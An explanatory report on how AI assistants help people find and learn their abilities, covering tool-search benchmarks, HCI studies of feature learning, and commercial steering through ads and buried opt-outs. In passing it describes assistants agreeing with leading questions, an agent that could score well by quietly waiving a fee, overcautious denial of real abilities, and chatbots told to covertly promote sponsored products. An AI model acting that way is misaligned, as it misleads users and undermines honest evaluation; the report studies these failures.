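The researchers compared the search method with giving a small model, Nova Micro, the whole register. With 10 tools, the model chose the right one 85% of the time, and the search method ranked it first 81% of the time. With 7,278 tools, the model's accuracy fell to 12% and the search method's to 39%. The search method became the more accurate of the two at about 500 tools. At the largest sizes, the register did not fit into Nova Micro's input, so the software dropped more than half of it in alphabetical order. A model with room for more text should therefore handle a longer register.

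Most of the search method's mistakes came from the search itself. In the largest register, the right tool reached the top 15 for about 56% of requests, and the language model then ranked it first in about 70% of those cases, so the method succeeded on about 39% of requests overall (0.56 × 0.70). A better model in step 3 would help only a little.

Fuller profiles made no consistent difference when the entries were already detailed. In a separate test of 1,000 tools whose entries contained only their names, fuller profiles raised the success rate from 8.5% to 34.1%. When the entries kept one sentence of description, the rate was 68.5% without fuller profiles. A developer who writes one clear sentence for each tool therefore helps more than a model that guesses from the name.

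Sorathiya and colleagues designed the method to choose a tool for a job, so an assistant that uses it to answer questions about itself would need further checks. The search returns its best matches even if none does what the person wants. If the bookkeeper asks, "Can you pay these invoices?" and the top result is a tool that only reads invoices, the assistant has to recognize that this tool can't pay them. If it finds a payment tool, it still has to check that her plan, settings and employer allow her to use it. If it finds nothing suitable, "I can't find a way to do that" is a safer answer than "No", because the search may have missed the right tool.

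### Finding a tool for someone else to use

Sometimes an assistant should show a person a tool they can use themselves. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its test of an agent at a fictional bank. The agent answers customers' requests using 698 documents about products, rules and procedures. It starts with 14 tools, and the documents mention another 51, each of which the agent has to find before anyone can use it.

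Some of these tools are for the customer. To hand one over, the agent has to:

1. recognise that the customer wants to do something;
2. find a document stating that customers can do it themselves with a particular tool;
3. give the customer access to that tool, using its exact name;
4. explain what it does and what to enter.

Describing the tool without giving access to it doesn't count, and the instructions tell the agent never to guess a tool's name.

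In another task, a language model plays a customer who wants to close a credit card because of its annual fee. The bank can waive the fee for one year for anyone who has been a customer for at least two years, but the customer doesn't know this and has instructions not to ask for a waiver. The agent has to find the rule, check that the customer qualifies, deal with an unpaid balance of $75, ask why the customer wants to leave and offer the waiver.

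The best agent, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, completed 25.5% of the 97 tasks. No agent succeeded in all four attempts at more than 13.4% of the tasks. When Shi and colleagues supplied exactly the documents each task required, the best score rose to 39.7%, achieved by Claude Opus 4.5, so finding the information was only part of the difficulty. When they gave the models all 698 documents at once, the top score was about 12%.

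These figures are for whole tasks, which needed between 1 and 33 tool calls, and one mistake could spoil the result. They don't measure how often an agent successfully handed a tool to a customer. Newer models will probably do better.

As with ChatGPT's router, even a perfect score would not show that a customer had learned anything. The score depends on whether the bank's records end up correct, so an agent that quietly waived the fee could score as well as one that explained the offer. Handing the customer a tool makes learning more likely, because the customer sees it, but a simulated customer can't show what a real one would remember. A bank could test this by asking real customers a month later what they would do about a fee on another card, and checking whether they mention the waiver.

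### Testing an assistant's answers about itself

A developer can test an assistant's description of itself by comparing its answers with the register. The register has to be correct first, so testers should try a sample of its entries on ordinary accounts. They can then proceed as follows:

1. Choose, for example, 100 abilities that the assistant has and 100 that it lacks. Include 20 on each side that changed in the past month. The missing ones should be things that people might plausibly request.
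2. Ask about each ability in a new conversation, using neutral wording such as "Can you find duplicate invoices?"
3. Ask again with leading questions, such as "You can find duplicate invoices, right?" and "You can't find duplicate invoices, can you?" If the answer changes with the wording, the assistant is agreeing with the user instead of checking.
4. Give the assistant the task itself. It may deny an ability in words and then use it when someone attaches a file.
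5. Repeat the test on accounts with different plans and settings.
6. Count omissions, where the assistant denies an ability it has, separately from false claims, where it affirms one it lacks.

*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) offers a useful method for testing missing abilities in step 4. It asks models questions, such as the current time in a named place, that they can answer only with a particular tool. In some tests the model has no tools, and in others it has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The second version is a good check on whether an assistant treats having some tool as having the right one.

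Testers should also count answers such as "I'm not sure", because an assistant that answered every question this way would make no omissions or false claims but would be no help. Such answers are still often better than a guess, especially if the assistant offers to try and trying would do no harm.

When an assistant doesn't know for certain what it can do, a change that improves one score will often worsen the other. Suppose that it estimates how likely it is to have each ability and says yes above some threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it confirm more of the abilities it has, but also more of those it lacks. The results might look like this:

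| How the assistant decides | Present abilities it confirms | Missing abilities it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes unless it is fairly sure the ability is missing | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Says yes only if it is fairly sure the ability is present | 70 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Checks the register first | 93 of 100 | 94 of 100 |

In this invented example, the cautious assistant in the second row answers 165 of 200 questions correctly, compared with 155 for the more confident one in the first. The cautious one would rank higher on a single accuracy score, even though it makes six times as many omissions. The ranking depends on what people ask. If 900 of every 1,000 questions were about abilities that the assistant has, the confident one would answer 915 correctly and the cautious one only 725.

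The two mistakes also have different consequences. If the assistant wrongly says that it can't find duplicate invoices, the bookkeeper loses an afternoon looking for them by hand. If it wrongly says that it has set a reminder to pay her taxes, she may get a fine. A developer could set a higher threshold for claiming abilities where a false claim would do serious damage. Checking the register can improve both scores because it gives the assistant better information, while changing the threshold only makes it more or less willing to say yes.

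Recently changed abilities show whether the assistant is really checking the register. If it confirms 78 of the 80 older abilities but only 8 of the 20 new ones, the testers should look in the register for the 12 it denied. If they are missing, somebody forgot to add them. If they are there, the assistant either didn't look or didn't find them.

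## Teaching people to use what they have found

Suppose the bookkeeper finally attaches her sales file and gets her totals by region. She could also ask which customers' orders have dropped, or which invoices look like duplicates. But she has what she needed and it is nearly five o'clock. Next month she will probably attach the file, ask for the same totals and stop there.

In 1987, John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson called this kind of behaviour the *paradox of the active user*. People use computers to get work done, so they don't stop to learn, even when an hour of learning would save them many hours of work. Carroll and Rosson attributed this to two biases. *Production bias* is the wish to get on with the task. *Assimilation bias* is the habit of understanding something new in terms of something familiar, which can help but misleads people when the two differ. Someone who thinks of an assistant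 as a search engine, for example, will type short questions and may never think of giving it a file.

Assimilation bias may matter more than technical background. In *The Impact of User Characteristics and Preferences on Performance*, Myers, Furqan and Zhu studied 50 people using an unfamiliar voice interface and found that assimilation bias had a widespread effect on how well they did, but programming experience did not.

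### Why people keep using slower methods

Cockburn and colleagues (2014), in *Supporting Novice to Expert Transitions in User Interfaces*, reviewed research on how people become experts and found that users persistently fail to adopt faster methods. The review distinguishes four kinds of improvement: getting quicker at one method, switching to a better one, learning about more functions, and finding better ways to approach a task. Repetition produces the first but can hinder the second, because the faster the bookkeeper gets at typing in figures, the less she seems to gain by attaching a file instead.

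Switching also has a cost at the start. Scarr, Cockburn and colleagues (2011), in *Dips and Ceilings*, call this the *performance dip*, because people get slower at first when they take up an unfamiliar method. Suppose that typing takes the bookkeeper 12 minutes a week. Attaching the file takes her 25 minutes the first time, 15 the second and 5 after that, including checking the results:

| Total minutes spent by the end of | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
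|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 | 60 |
| Attaching the file | 25 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 |

She doesn't come out ahead until the fifth week. If she judges the new method by her first attempt, she will reasonably go back to typing.

A designer can make the dip smaller or make the later gain easier to see. Malacria, Scarr and colleagues took the second approach with *skillometers*, small displays that show how much time a person could save with keyboard shortcuts and which keys to press. The display also shows the benefit as the person uses more shortcuts.

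Scarr and colleagues built a program called Blur to make it easier to switch from clicking commands to typing them. When someone clicked on a command, Blur briefly displayed a name that they could type instead next time. Twenty people tried it on repetitive PowerPoint tasks. All of them started typing commands within the first three trials, while none took up PowerPoint's built-in Alt-key shortcuts. Their performance dipped only slightly when they switched, and they ended up faster than with either the mouse or the shortcuts. But repeating a task in a laboratory makes the benefit obvious within minutes, and someone who does a task once a month could take a year to get as much practice.

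People may also learn only a few new methods at a time. Scarr and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Grossman, Dragicevic and Balakrishnan in which the software forced people to repeat each menu choice with its keyboard shortcut. Participants used shortcuts for 72.8% of their selections, but they could have reached about that figure by knowing only six shortcuts.

### Reduced versions and guided practice

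Carroll and Carrithers called their cut-down word processor for beginners a "training wheels" system. It blocked functions that could lead beginners into errors and confusion. *Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System* reports that it made learning more efficient in two experiments, one in which people learned by doing and one in which they learned from a book.

In *Learning a word processing system with training wheels and guided exploration*, Catrambone and Carroll (1987) tested whether skills learned on the reduced version carry over to the full program. After moving to the full program, learners who had started with training wheels performed advanced editing functions better than those who had trained on the full program. Perhaps they had spent less time recovering from mistakes and so learned the basics properly.

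This need not conflict with Findlater and McGrenere's finding that starting with fewer commands leaves people less aware of the advanced ones, because the two experiments measured different things. Someone can do an advanced task well when asked and still not know what else the program offers. Designers of a reduced version therefore need to tell people about the other features at some point.

Restricting what an AI assistant does makes more sense than restricting what people can type. The bookkeeper's assistant could work on a copy of her file and draft emails without sending them. After she has checked several drafts, it could offer to send the next one with her approval.

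Carroll and Kay, in *Prompting, feedback and error correction in the design of a scenario machine*, tried a stricter kind of training that allowed learners only one path through a word processor. They compared four versions with training on the commercial program. Learners who used the restricted versions did better overall at getting started, and a version that combined prompts with automatic correction was particularly efficient. But a person who can follow only one path doesn't have to decide which function a task needs, as the bookkeeper will have to next month.

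Practising on a real task gives people a reason to make that decision. At the end of the month, the assistant could take the bookkeeper through attaching her own file, then compare its totals with the ones she has already typed in. This would get some of her work done, and she could see whether the totals were right. The next month, it could wait for her to start the task. The training-wheels experiments compared versions of a program, so they don't measure how much people gain from practising on their own files. But someone with a deadline is more likely to accept help with today's work than a lesson about an invented company.

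### Hints that fade with skill

If hints never change, experienced users have to read past advice they no longer need. *Learnability through Adaptive Discovery Tools in Voice User Interfaces* (Furqan, Myers and Zhu, 2017) describes DiscoverCal, a voice-controlled calendar designed to avoid this. A wall-mounted screen shows suggestions for what to say. These depend on what the person is doing and how well they have done so far, and include more complex commands as the person improves.

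Furqan's (2017) master's thesis on DiscoverCal found the adaptive approach only "slightly more favorable" for learnability and concluded that it needed more work. *Adaptable Utterances in Voice User Interfaces to Increase Learnability* (Myers, Furqan and Zhu, 2018) reports that several people were confused because they did not know why the menu had changed. It mentions a similar problem with an earlier voice system, TRAVELS, which stopped guiding people once it classified them as no longer beginners. Errors rose for a while, and the change confused some users. Office 2000's self-adjusting menus had the same fault.

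Some people may not look at the hints. In *Patterns for How Users Overcome Obstacles in Voice User Interfaces*, Myers, Furqan and colleagues (2018) watched 12 people use DiscoverCal over three sessions. Participants who ran into trouble were more likely to guess than to use the visual aids or remember a command.

A hint should therefore fade only after a person has used the option without it. Someone who clicks "Attach your sales file" six times has shown that they can follow a hint, but not that they could manage alone. The assistant could shorten the hint before removing it, explain why, and bring it back after a long gap. The DiscoverCal paper also suggests letting people see and edit what the system has recorded about them. That record has to be simple to view and edit. The paper cites a search system whose editable user profiles made its results worse until its designers replaced them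 with a clearer, more visual version.

### Recommendations from what similar people use

People often learn about a function by watching a colleague. CommunityCommands, an add-on for AutoCAD, tried to do the same job for people who had no expert sitting beside them. It works as follows:

1. The add-on records the commands a person uses.
2. It gives each command a higher score if the person uses it often and few other people use it. This stops commands that everybody uses from dominating the results.
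3. It looks for other commands that tend to go with the high-scoring ones in the records of other AutoCAD users.
4. It removes every command the person has already used and lists the best of the rest beside the drawing.

Clicking a recommendation runs the command, and hovering over it shows an explanation. The recommendations don't pop up, so people can ignore the list until they have time. The public version downloaded a table of related commands and worked out the recommendations on each person's computer, so people didn't have to send anyone a record of their work.

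Li (2011) and four colleagues tested CommunityCommands on people who used AutoCAD for more than 20 hours a week. They recruited 52, of whom 32 completed the six-week study. For four weeks, the software only recorded commands. For the last two, it also displayed five recommendations at a time. The researchers counted how many commands each person used that had not appeared in their records before, and used the first four weeks to predict what would have happened without recommendations:

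| Week | Recommendations | New commands per person | Predicted without recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 9.1 | |
| 4 | No | 7.8 | |
| 5 | Yes | 17.5 | 6.1 |
| 6 | Yes | 12.1 | 5.2 |

Week 5 was significantly higher than weeks 3 and 4, but week 6 was not. There was no control group, so the comparison depends on the prediction. Some of the rise may also have come from curiosity about a new feature, which would help explain why it shrank after a week.

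In week 5, people used an average of 5.6 new commands that the software had recommended and 11.9 that it hadn't. The researchers think people came across most of the unrecommended ones while trying the recommended ones. If so, a good suggestion can lead people to explore more widely. But the 11.9 commands are almost twice the total that the researchers predicted for that week, so the prediction may simply have been too low.

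The recommendations reflected each person's recent work in one week and their whole history in the other. People used 5.2 of the recent-work recommendations and 2.8 of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. They preferred the recent-work version by 56% to 16%.

A public release of the add-on gave a better idea of whether people kept using the commands they had tried. *Deploying CommunityCommands* (Li, Matejka and colleagues, 2014) reports that about 1,100 people installed it in a year. The add-on tracked which commands each person already used for at least ten days of use, or 200 commands, before recommending any. People who got past this stage used an average of 21.4 recommended commands at least once, but only 7.3 of them at least 20 times. So about two-thirds of the commands people tried did not become regular habits, at least while the add-on was installed.

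Even the 7.3 may overstate how much people learned. The average includes only people who chose to download the add-on and didn't give up early, and some of them will have known the commands already. Once someone used a recommended command, it also moved to a list of recent commands on the same panel, where they could click it again without remembering it.

An AI assistant would find such recommendations harder to make because it has to infer what someone is doing from a conversation, whereas AutoCAD's commands have names. If it puts all arithmetic in one category, it can't distinguish the bookkeeper from a colleague who attaches whole files. Like White's skill recommender, it also can't learn from usage records about options that nobody has found.

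### New abilities and old failures

Experienced users, unlike beginners, may have outdated knowledge of an assistant. Suppose the bookkeeper had tried to attach a spreadsheet in early 2023, when ChatGPT could not read one. She would have learned that it didn't work and kept typing instead, so nothing in her later conversations would have shown her that this had changed.

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi et al., 2019) advises developers to notify users when an AI system gains or changes an ability. This is the last of its 18 guidelines. The researchers asked 49 design practitioners to apply the guidelines to 20 products, which tested whether the guidelines were clear and relevant, but not whether notifying users changes what they do.

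Release notes mostly reach people curious enough to read them. They also tend to describe only the feature, so the bookkeeper would have to connect it herself with something she gave up on years ago. A notice shown during a relevant task makes that connection for her. Blur similarly showed people another method just as they used the old one, but it suggested commands that were new to them rather than ones that had failed.

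A recommender can make the problem worse. CommunityCommands left out any command the person had ever used, so someone who tried a command once and failed would not see it recommended. New commands are also hard to recommend, because nobody's records include them yet. Li and colleagues suggested giving more weight to recent use so that the software could recommend new commands after each release, but they had not tried this.

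An assistant could instead keep a record of what it failed to do:

1. When it can't carry out a request, it saves a short description of the task, if the person agrees, but not their files.
2. When developers add an ability to the capability register, they search these descriptions for requests that it might now fulfil.
3. They test the ability on similar material and discard the matches that still fail.
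4. The next time the person starts such a task, the assistant mentions the earlier failure and offers to try again.

The third step matters because people may not give an assistant another chance. If a new feature works on 80% of the files that used to fail, one in five of the people invited back to try it will be disappointed again.

A trial could show whether it is worth telling people that the AI can now do something it previously failed to do for them. The developer could randomly assign 3,000 people with a recorded failure to get release notes only, a notice during a similar task, or an offer to retry the original request. After three months, it could compare how many people in each group use the ability successfully, counting everyone who has left as a non-user. People who have left are the most likely to remember the failure, and notices inside the product won't reach them.

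### Do people get better with experience?

If people learn by using an assistant, their use of it should grow. *Building abundant intelligence* (OpenAI, July 2026) reported that six months after signing up, people send roughly 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for about twice as many kinds of work. Sarah Friar, who wrote it, linked this to growing confidence in the technology.

The figures come from OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which covers a 0.1% sample of people who opened accounts between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026. The analysts followed them until 31 May, so only those who joined by about the end of November could be followed for six months. They used software to sort the messages into 53 categories and compared each person's first 28 days with their latest 28.

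The claim about kinds of work is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI counted every category a person had *ever* tried, and that count can't go down. Someone who used ChatGPT for five things in the first month, then tried one new use just once in each of the next five months, would double their count while still regularly using ChatGPT for only five things.

The rise in messages could partly reflect who stayed. Suppose 100 people sign up. Forty find ChatGPT useful and send nine messages a day, and the other sixty send four, so the average is six. If the sixty leave and the forty carry on as before, the average rises by 50%, to nine, even though nobody has learned anything.

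Comparing people with their own first month doesn't necessarily solve this. If 100 people each send six messages a day, and half of them go up to nine while the other half stop, use rises by 50% among those who remain but falls by 25% overall. OpenAI left out people who sent nothing in their first 28 days, but didn't explain in its note on the method how it treated people who stopped later. If it counted them as zero, the growth would be much more impressive.

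*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) looked at results as well as the amount of use. Using conversations from one week in February, it compared people who had signed up for Anthropic's assistant, Claude, at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The difference fell to about three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and was about four when it also accounted for factors such as the model and the country. Longer-standing users were also more likely to work through a task with Claude step by step and less likely to hand over the whole task.

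This comparison has an advantage over OpenAI's. ChatGPT changed between October and May, so people may have used it more because it got better. Anthropic compared both groups in the same week, when they had access to the same models. But Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and its judgments may have reflected how clear people's requests were as well as how useful the results were.

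Anthropic acknowledges that early users may differ from later ones, and that people who signed up a year ago and left are missing from its data. Controlling for task or country can't correct for their absence. If people who fail more often are more likely to leave, longer-standing users will have a higher success rate even if nobody improves. To measure how much people learn, a company would have to follow everyone who joined in a given month, report how many left, and compare the success of those who stayed with their own success at the start. It would also have to compare them with new users at each point, to separate learning from improvements to the assistant.

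### Testing whether people remember

A retention test shows more directly whether a hint has taught people anything. The developer removes the hint, waits, and sets a new task that needs the same option. Catrambone and Carroll's experiment is a useful model for part of this test because it removed the training-wheels interface and gave people more advanced work.

A developer could test a hint about attaching files as follows:

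1. Randomly assign 400 people who don't use the option to two groups of 200. Show the hint to one group for a month.
2. Remove every version of the hint, including recent-file lists and suggestions in the assistant's replies.
3. Wait at least as long as the usual gap between such tasks. For monthly accounts, six weeks would be reasonable.
4. Give both groups a task that looks different but needs the same option, such as finding the overdue bills in a folder of 60 supplier invoices. Don't mention attachments.
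5. Record who uses the option without help and gets a correct result.
6. Add a task that is quicker by hand, such as adding three figures, to see whether people have learned when the option is worth using.

Suppose that during the first month, 140 people in the group with the hint use the option, compared with 20 in the other group. On the later task, the numbers are 70 and 30. The hint raised use by 60 percentage points while it was on the screen and by 20 points after it was gone, so about a third of the gain lasted.

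The developer should divide the number of successes by everyone who was in the group at the start. If 150 of the 200 people who had the hint come back for the later task and 70 succeed, that is 47% of those who returned but 35% of the original group. Using the first figure would repeat the mistake of leaving out people who gave up.

More teaching isn't always the right response to a poor result. If the bookkeeper needs an option only once a year, for her tax return, she will probably forget it however well she learned it, so a button that is still there next April would help her more than another lesson.

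## Keeping discovery from becoming promotion or concealment

Suppose the bookkeeper asks her assistant how to get customers to pay sooner, and it recommends an invoicing program. It may be the best program for her, or its maker may have paid for the recommendation. Whoever decides what people discover through an assistant also influences what they choose, and a company can misuse that influence in three ways. It can promote options that earn it money. It can bury options that cost it money, such as cancelling a subscription. Or it can present a narrow selection as complete, for example by listing three invoicing programs without mentioning the dozens of others.

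An assistant can do all of this without making a single false statement, so comparing its answers with a capability register won't catch it.

### Website choices that people couldn't find

Websites offer some of the best evidence on how options get buried, because many have to provide choices that their owners would rather nobody used. Habib, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Analysis of Data Deletion and Opt-Out Choices on 150 Websites*, checked English-language sites ranging from very popular to fairly obscure. Of the sites that sent marketing emails, 89% let people opt out, as did 89% of those that used targeted advertising. Across all the sites, 74% offered some way to delete data.

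Most of the options existed, but they were often hard to reach. Only 27 privacy policies linked directly to a deletion tool or form, while 81 told people to send an email. Amazon listed 79 kinds of message before the option to stop them all. The *New York Times* deletion form took 38 actions, such as clicks and ticked boxes. Fifteen links were broken or led to the wrong place.

These counts come from researchers who were looking for the shortest route. Habib, Pearman and colleagues (2020), in *It’s a scavenger hunt*, watched 24 people look for such choices on nine websites. Each person had two tasks, chosen from stopping marketing emails, stopping targeted advertisements and deleting personal data. Anyone who got stuck, or was still trying after eight minutes, received a hint. Almost everyone needed help to find the right setting or policy, and they took many more actions than necessary:

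| Where the choice was | Actions on the shortest route | Actions people took |
|---|---|---|
| Account settings | 9.0 | 26.1 |
| A link in the privacy policy | 22.3 | 37.5 |
| Written instructions in the privacy policy | 9.3 | 57.6 |

The shortest routes through account settings and written instructions were almost equally long, but people took more than twice as many actions with the instructions as with the settings. An expert who counts the clicks on the shortest route can therefore badly underestimate how hard an option is to use.

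RuneScape, a gaming site, listed data rights that looked like buttons but did nothing when clicked (false affordances). On CoinMarketCap, most people trying to stop targeted ads clicked a link to a browser extension that blocks only Google's analytics. All four people who had to stop emails from *Food & Wine* clicked the prominent "subscribe" button on the home page, expecting to unsubscribe there, but the opt-out was in the privacy policy.

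Twenty-four people are too few to show how often this happens. But they were probably more comfortable with technology than most, so other people are unlikely to do better. Neither study shows that the websites hid anything on purpose. Careless design can have the same result, but a company has more reason to fix a broken "subscribe" button than a broken "unsubscribe" link.

### Similar choices in AI assistants

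AI companies face the same temptation when they ask to train models on people's conversations. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking people on Claude's consumer plans to allow this. Existing users saw a pop-up with a large "Accept" button for the new terms and, below it, a smaller switch for training that was already on. Refusing took only one extra click, far fewer than on most of the websites, but someone who pressed "Accept" without reading further also agreed to training. People could change the setting later, but that didn't remove their data from models Anthropic had already trained.

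A delete option can be easy to find and still not do what people expect. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*. OpenAI opposed the order and explained it publicly. But until the requirement ended that September, OpenAI still stored many people's chats after they pressed "delete" and the chats disappeared from their screens.

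A person who wants an assistant to forget something may have to find several controls, and could think they had finished after finding the first. In 2025, ChatGPT stored saved memories separately from conversations, so deleting a chat about an illness did not delete a memory saved from it. ChatGPT's advertising settings, introduced in 2026, include another switch for whether it uses past chats and memory to choose advertisements.

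A company loses money when customers cancel. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle US government claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made it hard to leave. Amazon did not admit wrongdoing, and Prime isn't an AI assistant, but companies that sell assistants by subscription have the same incentive to keep people from cancelling. A company that uses an assistant for customer service also saves money if the assistant never mentions that people can speak to a human.

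A company can also make a costly option less visible without removing it, as OpenAI did when it stopped automatically routing free users' questions to reasoning models.

### ChatGPT's app suggestions and advertisements

In early December 2025, ChatGPT users began sharing screenshots of what looked like advertisements. One showed a suggestion to install an app from Peloton, the exercise company, in an unrelated conversation. TechSpot reported that subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan were among those who complained. Daniel McAuley of OpenAI replied on 1 December, "This is not an ad (there's no financial component)", but admitted that the irrelevant suggestion was confusing. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI faced questions after ChatGPT surfaced app prompts for paid users*, some people also received suggestions for music apps that contradicted their stated preferences, and nobody could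 turn the suggestions off.

On 5 December, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, admitted that "we fell short". OpenAI switched off such suggestions while it worked to make them more precise, and Chen said it was looking at controls that would let people reduce or stop them, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI walks back ad-like app suggestions in ChatGPT*. The next day, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, denied that OpenAI was testing ads. Startup Daily's *Now you’re hallucinating* quotes him as writing that any screenshots were "either not real or not ads".

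There is no evidence that Peloton paid for the suggestion. But OpenAI had launched its app platform in October and had its own reasons for wanting people to use it, so the suggestion may not have been meant to help users even if Peloton didn't pay. It was also a poor hint because it was unrelated to what people were doing.

Real advertisements followed within weeks. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it would label advertisements, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. It began testing them in the United States on 9 February with adults on the Free and Go plans. The advertisements appeared below the answers, and OpenAI kept them away from sensitive topics such as health and politics.

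OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that people could dismiss an advertisement, find out why they were seeing it, delete their advertising data or turn off personalisation. Free users could also opt out of all advertisements if they accepted fewer messages a day. The lower limit disadvantages people who opt out, but OpenAI states it openly, which is different from hiding the option.

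The business grew quickly. By the end of August, it was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports an early American study in which the search-marketing firm SE Ranking tried 50,000 prompts and found advertisements on 25% to 30% of commercial queries. In October, OpenAI announced an expansion to 89 countries and said that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service.

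OpenAI's description of how it chooses advertisements has also changed. In February, it planned to show the ad most relevant to the chat first. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), by October a custom language model was interpreting what people wanted over several messages and running auctions. An auction can still take relevance into account, but it normally also depends on advertisers' bids.

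OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* defends advertising partly on the grounds that it can show people "options they might not have found otherwise". Some advertisements do this. A small company's invoicing program might suit the bookkeeper perfectly, and she might never hear of it without the advertisement. Advertising revenue also helps pay for free access. But advertisers pay to promote the options they sell, and nobody is likely to buy an advertisement telling her that she can already do the job with her spreadsheet.

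### Whether people recognise paid suggestions

In March, OpenAI reported that advertisements had not affected its measures of trust and that few people dismissed the ads. Those results offer little reassurance, because experiments suggest that people often don't notice when a chatbot is promoting something.

For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product advertisements into its answers. The 179 participants used a version with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled ones. Even with the label, 49% of participants noticed no advertisements. People rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers with none, but called the practice manipulative and intrusive once they knew about it. Very few clicked the label to learn more. Several asked the chatbot about its advertising instead, so a chatbot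 that carries advertisements should be able to answer such questions and change its advertising settings.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* measured what people chose. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to pick one from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have picked one about 20% of the time. They then promoted these books in five ways:

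| How they promoted the sponsored books | People who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| High in ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

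Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The overall score is the average across people. With the openly persuasive chatbot, only 22.3% of people reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it favoured. As in the audit of the invented company, most failures were failures to notice.

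The difference between 61.2% and 55.5% was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives no clear evidence that labels helped, though it can't rule out a small benefit. In another experiment, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent before they talked to it made it less persuasive. Of those who saw this notice, 79.1% later remembered it, but memory is an imperfect check because 29.5% of people who saw no label remembered one saying they were talking to an AI. The conversations were also about policies rather than products.

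Salvi and colleagues also offered people a dollar instead of their book. About a third kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, and by 1.2 points in the search group. Most people apparently didn't mind the promotion much. But the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others on average. Real sponsors may have more expensive products to sell. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites earlier research in which most of 23 models, after only a gentle instruction to favour a sponsored flight, recommended it even though it cost about twice as much as the alternative.

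OpenAI's advertisements sit apart from the answers, so they most resemble the neutral list in the second row, where promotion had little effect. The promise to keep the answers independent therefore matters more than the label. In January, OpenAI described future advertisements that people could ask questions about in the chat before buying. If the model's replies favoured the advertiser, these advertisements would be closer to the persuasive chatbot, even if the label stayed on the screen.

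Using a voice assistant often doesn't necessarily teach people which company is behind what they hear. In *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (2019), Major, Huang and colleagues played clips of Alexa to 237 people, who often could not tell Amazon's own functions from skills made by other companies, even after learning that both existed. Frequent users were more likely to mistake an outside skill for one of Amazon's. Both kinds came in the same voice, much as a partner's app and ChatGPT's own suggestion can appear in the same chat.

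### What the law requires

European law contains several rules about how easily people must be able to find or use a choice, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR):

| Law | What it requires | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 7(3) | "It shall be as easy to withdraw as to give consent" | Applies only when a company relies on consent |
| GDPR, Article 21 | Companies must tell people about their right to object, separately from other information | Outside direct marketing, a company with compelling grounds can refuse |
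| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms must not design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users | A private chat may not count as an online platform |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, Annex I, point 11a | Search results must disclose advertisements and payments for a higher ranking | May not cover suggestions that nobody searched for |
| Directive 2023/2673 | Online sellers must provide a prominent way to withdraw from a contract, and financial firms that use online tools must let customers reach a human | Covers the short period for changing one's mind, not every later cancellation |

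The rule on consent is the easiest to test, because giving consent and withdrawing it can be compared within the same product. If someone can allow training with one click but needs nine to withdraw, the company has broken the rule. This test doesn't apply to a company that relies on its "legitimate interests" instead of consent. That company has to tell people that they can object and make the option noticeable, but not necessarily quick to use.

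Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans deceptive design. It mentions making it harder to leave a service than to join, giving one choice more prominence, and asking repeatedly about a choice someone has already made. But the ban doesn't apply to practices that the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also partly addresses incomplete lists. Under its Article 7(4a), a service that lets people search the products of different sellers must explain the main factors behind its ranking, in a place they can easily reach from the results.

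In the United States, the rules vary more by subject and state. The CAN-SPAM Act requires marketing emails to explain clearly how to opt out, and gives companies ten business days to honor a request. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges on subscriptions sold online. California's privacy regulations (section 7004) come closest to the European rule on consent, because the route to a more private option can't be longer or harder than the route to a less private one.

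### If every ordering steers people

Some arrangements are worse than others, even though none is completely neutral. Something has to come first, and even an alphabetical list favours companies whose names begin with A. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, putting sponsored books first in an otherwise neutral list had little effect, while telling the chatbot to argue for them more than doubled the share of people who chose one.

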